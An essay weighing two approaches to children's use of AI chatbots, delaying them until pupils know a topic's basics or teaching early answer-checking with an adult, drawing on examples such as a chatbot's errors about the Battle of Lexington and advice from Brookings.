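Tiffany Li has suggested that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students know enough to question the answers. She told Stevens News that a chatbot may be the wrong tool for students who are just starting to learn a concept, but could help once they know the basics and are preparing for a test.

Education Week describes a chatbot that was asked about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It said that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. A pupil who has already studied the battle might catch both mistakes, but a beginner has no reason to doubt either statement.

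The evidence for teaching the basics before introducing a chatbot is weaker than it looks. In the statistics course, prior knowledge seems to have protected learners' scores without leading them to report more errors, so teaching the basics may limit the damage from false answers without helping pupils notice them. The researchers also compared people who already differed in knowledge, rather than teaching some learners the basics first and giving others the chatbot straight away.

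Waiting also has a drawback, which that experiment couldn't measure because the chatbot's errors were planted. If a chatbot is wrong only a few percent of the time, a beginner who does without it misses many correct explanations for each false one she avoids. Whether she is worse off depends on what she would use instead. With a good textbook or teacher she loses little by waiting, but a pupil stuck on her homework at 9 p.m. may have neither.

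Schools also can't enforce the rule outside the classroom, and most American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork. A minimum age wouldn't be enough either, because pupils of every age keep starting new topics.

Children can instead start learning to check answers early, with an adult present. Brookings (2026), an American research institute, advises parents to review an AI's answer with their child and find at least one credible source that confirms it. This could show children when the chatbot was wrong, which they usually don't find out. Brookings also suggests that children check at least three other reliable sources before using information from AI. Most adults wouldn't manage three checks for every fact, and a child may well ignore such a strict rule.

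The adult should also have the child do some of the checking herself. A study reported by MIT News found that people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. AI systems that asked questions were more likely to help people learn than ones that simply gave answers.

These two proposals are compatible because learning a subject is separate from learning to check answers. A school could keep chatbots out of the first lessons on a new topic while letting pupils practise catching errors on topics they already know well. For example, a nine-year-old who is an expert on Pokémon can discover that a chatbot makes things up without risking learning anything false about fractions.

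This combination seems better than either proposal alone, but nobody has tested it, and the practice may not carry over to other tasks. The Chicago students who checked their facts in one exercise but submitted non-existent sources in the next were older and had just had a lesson on that danger.
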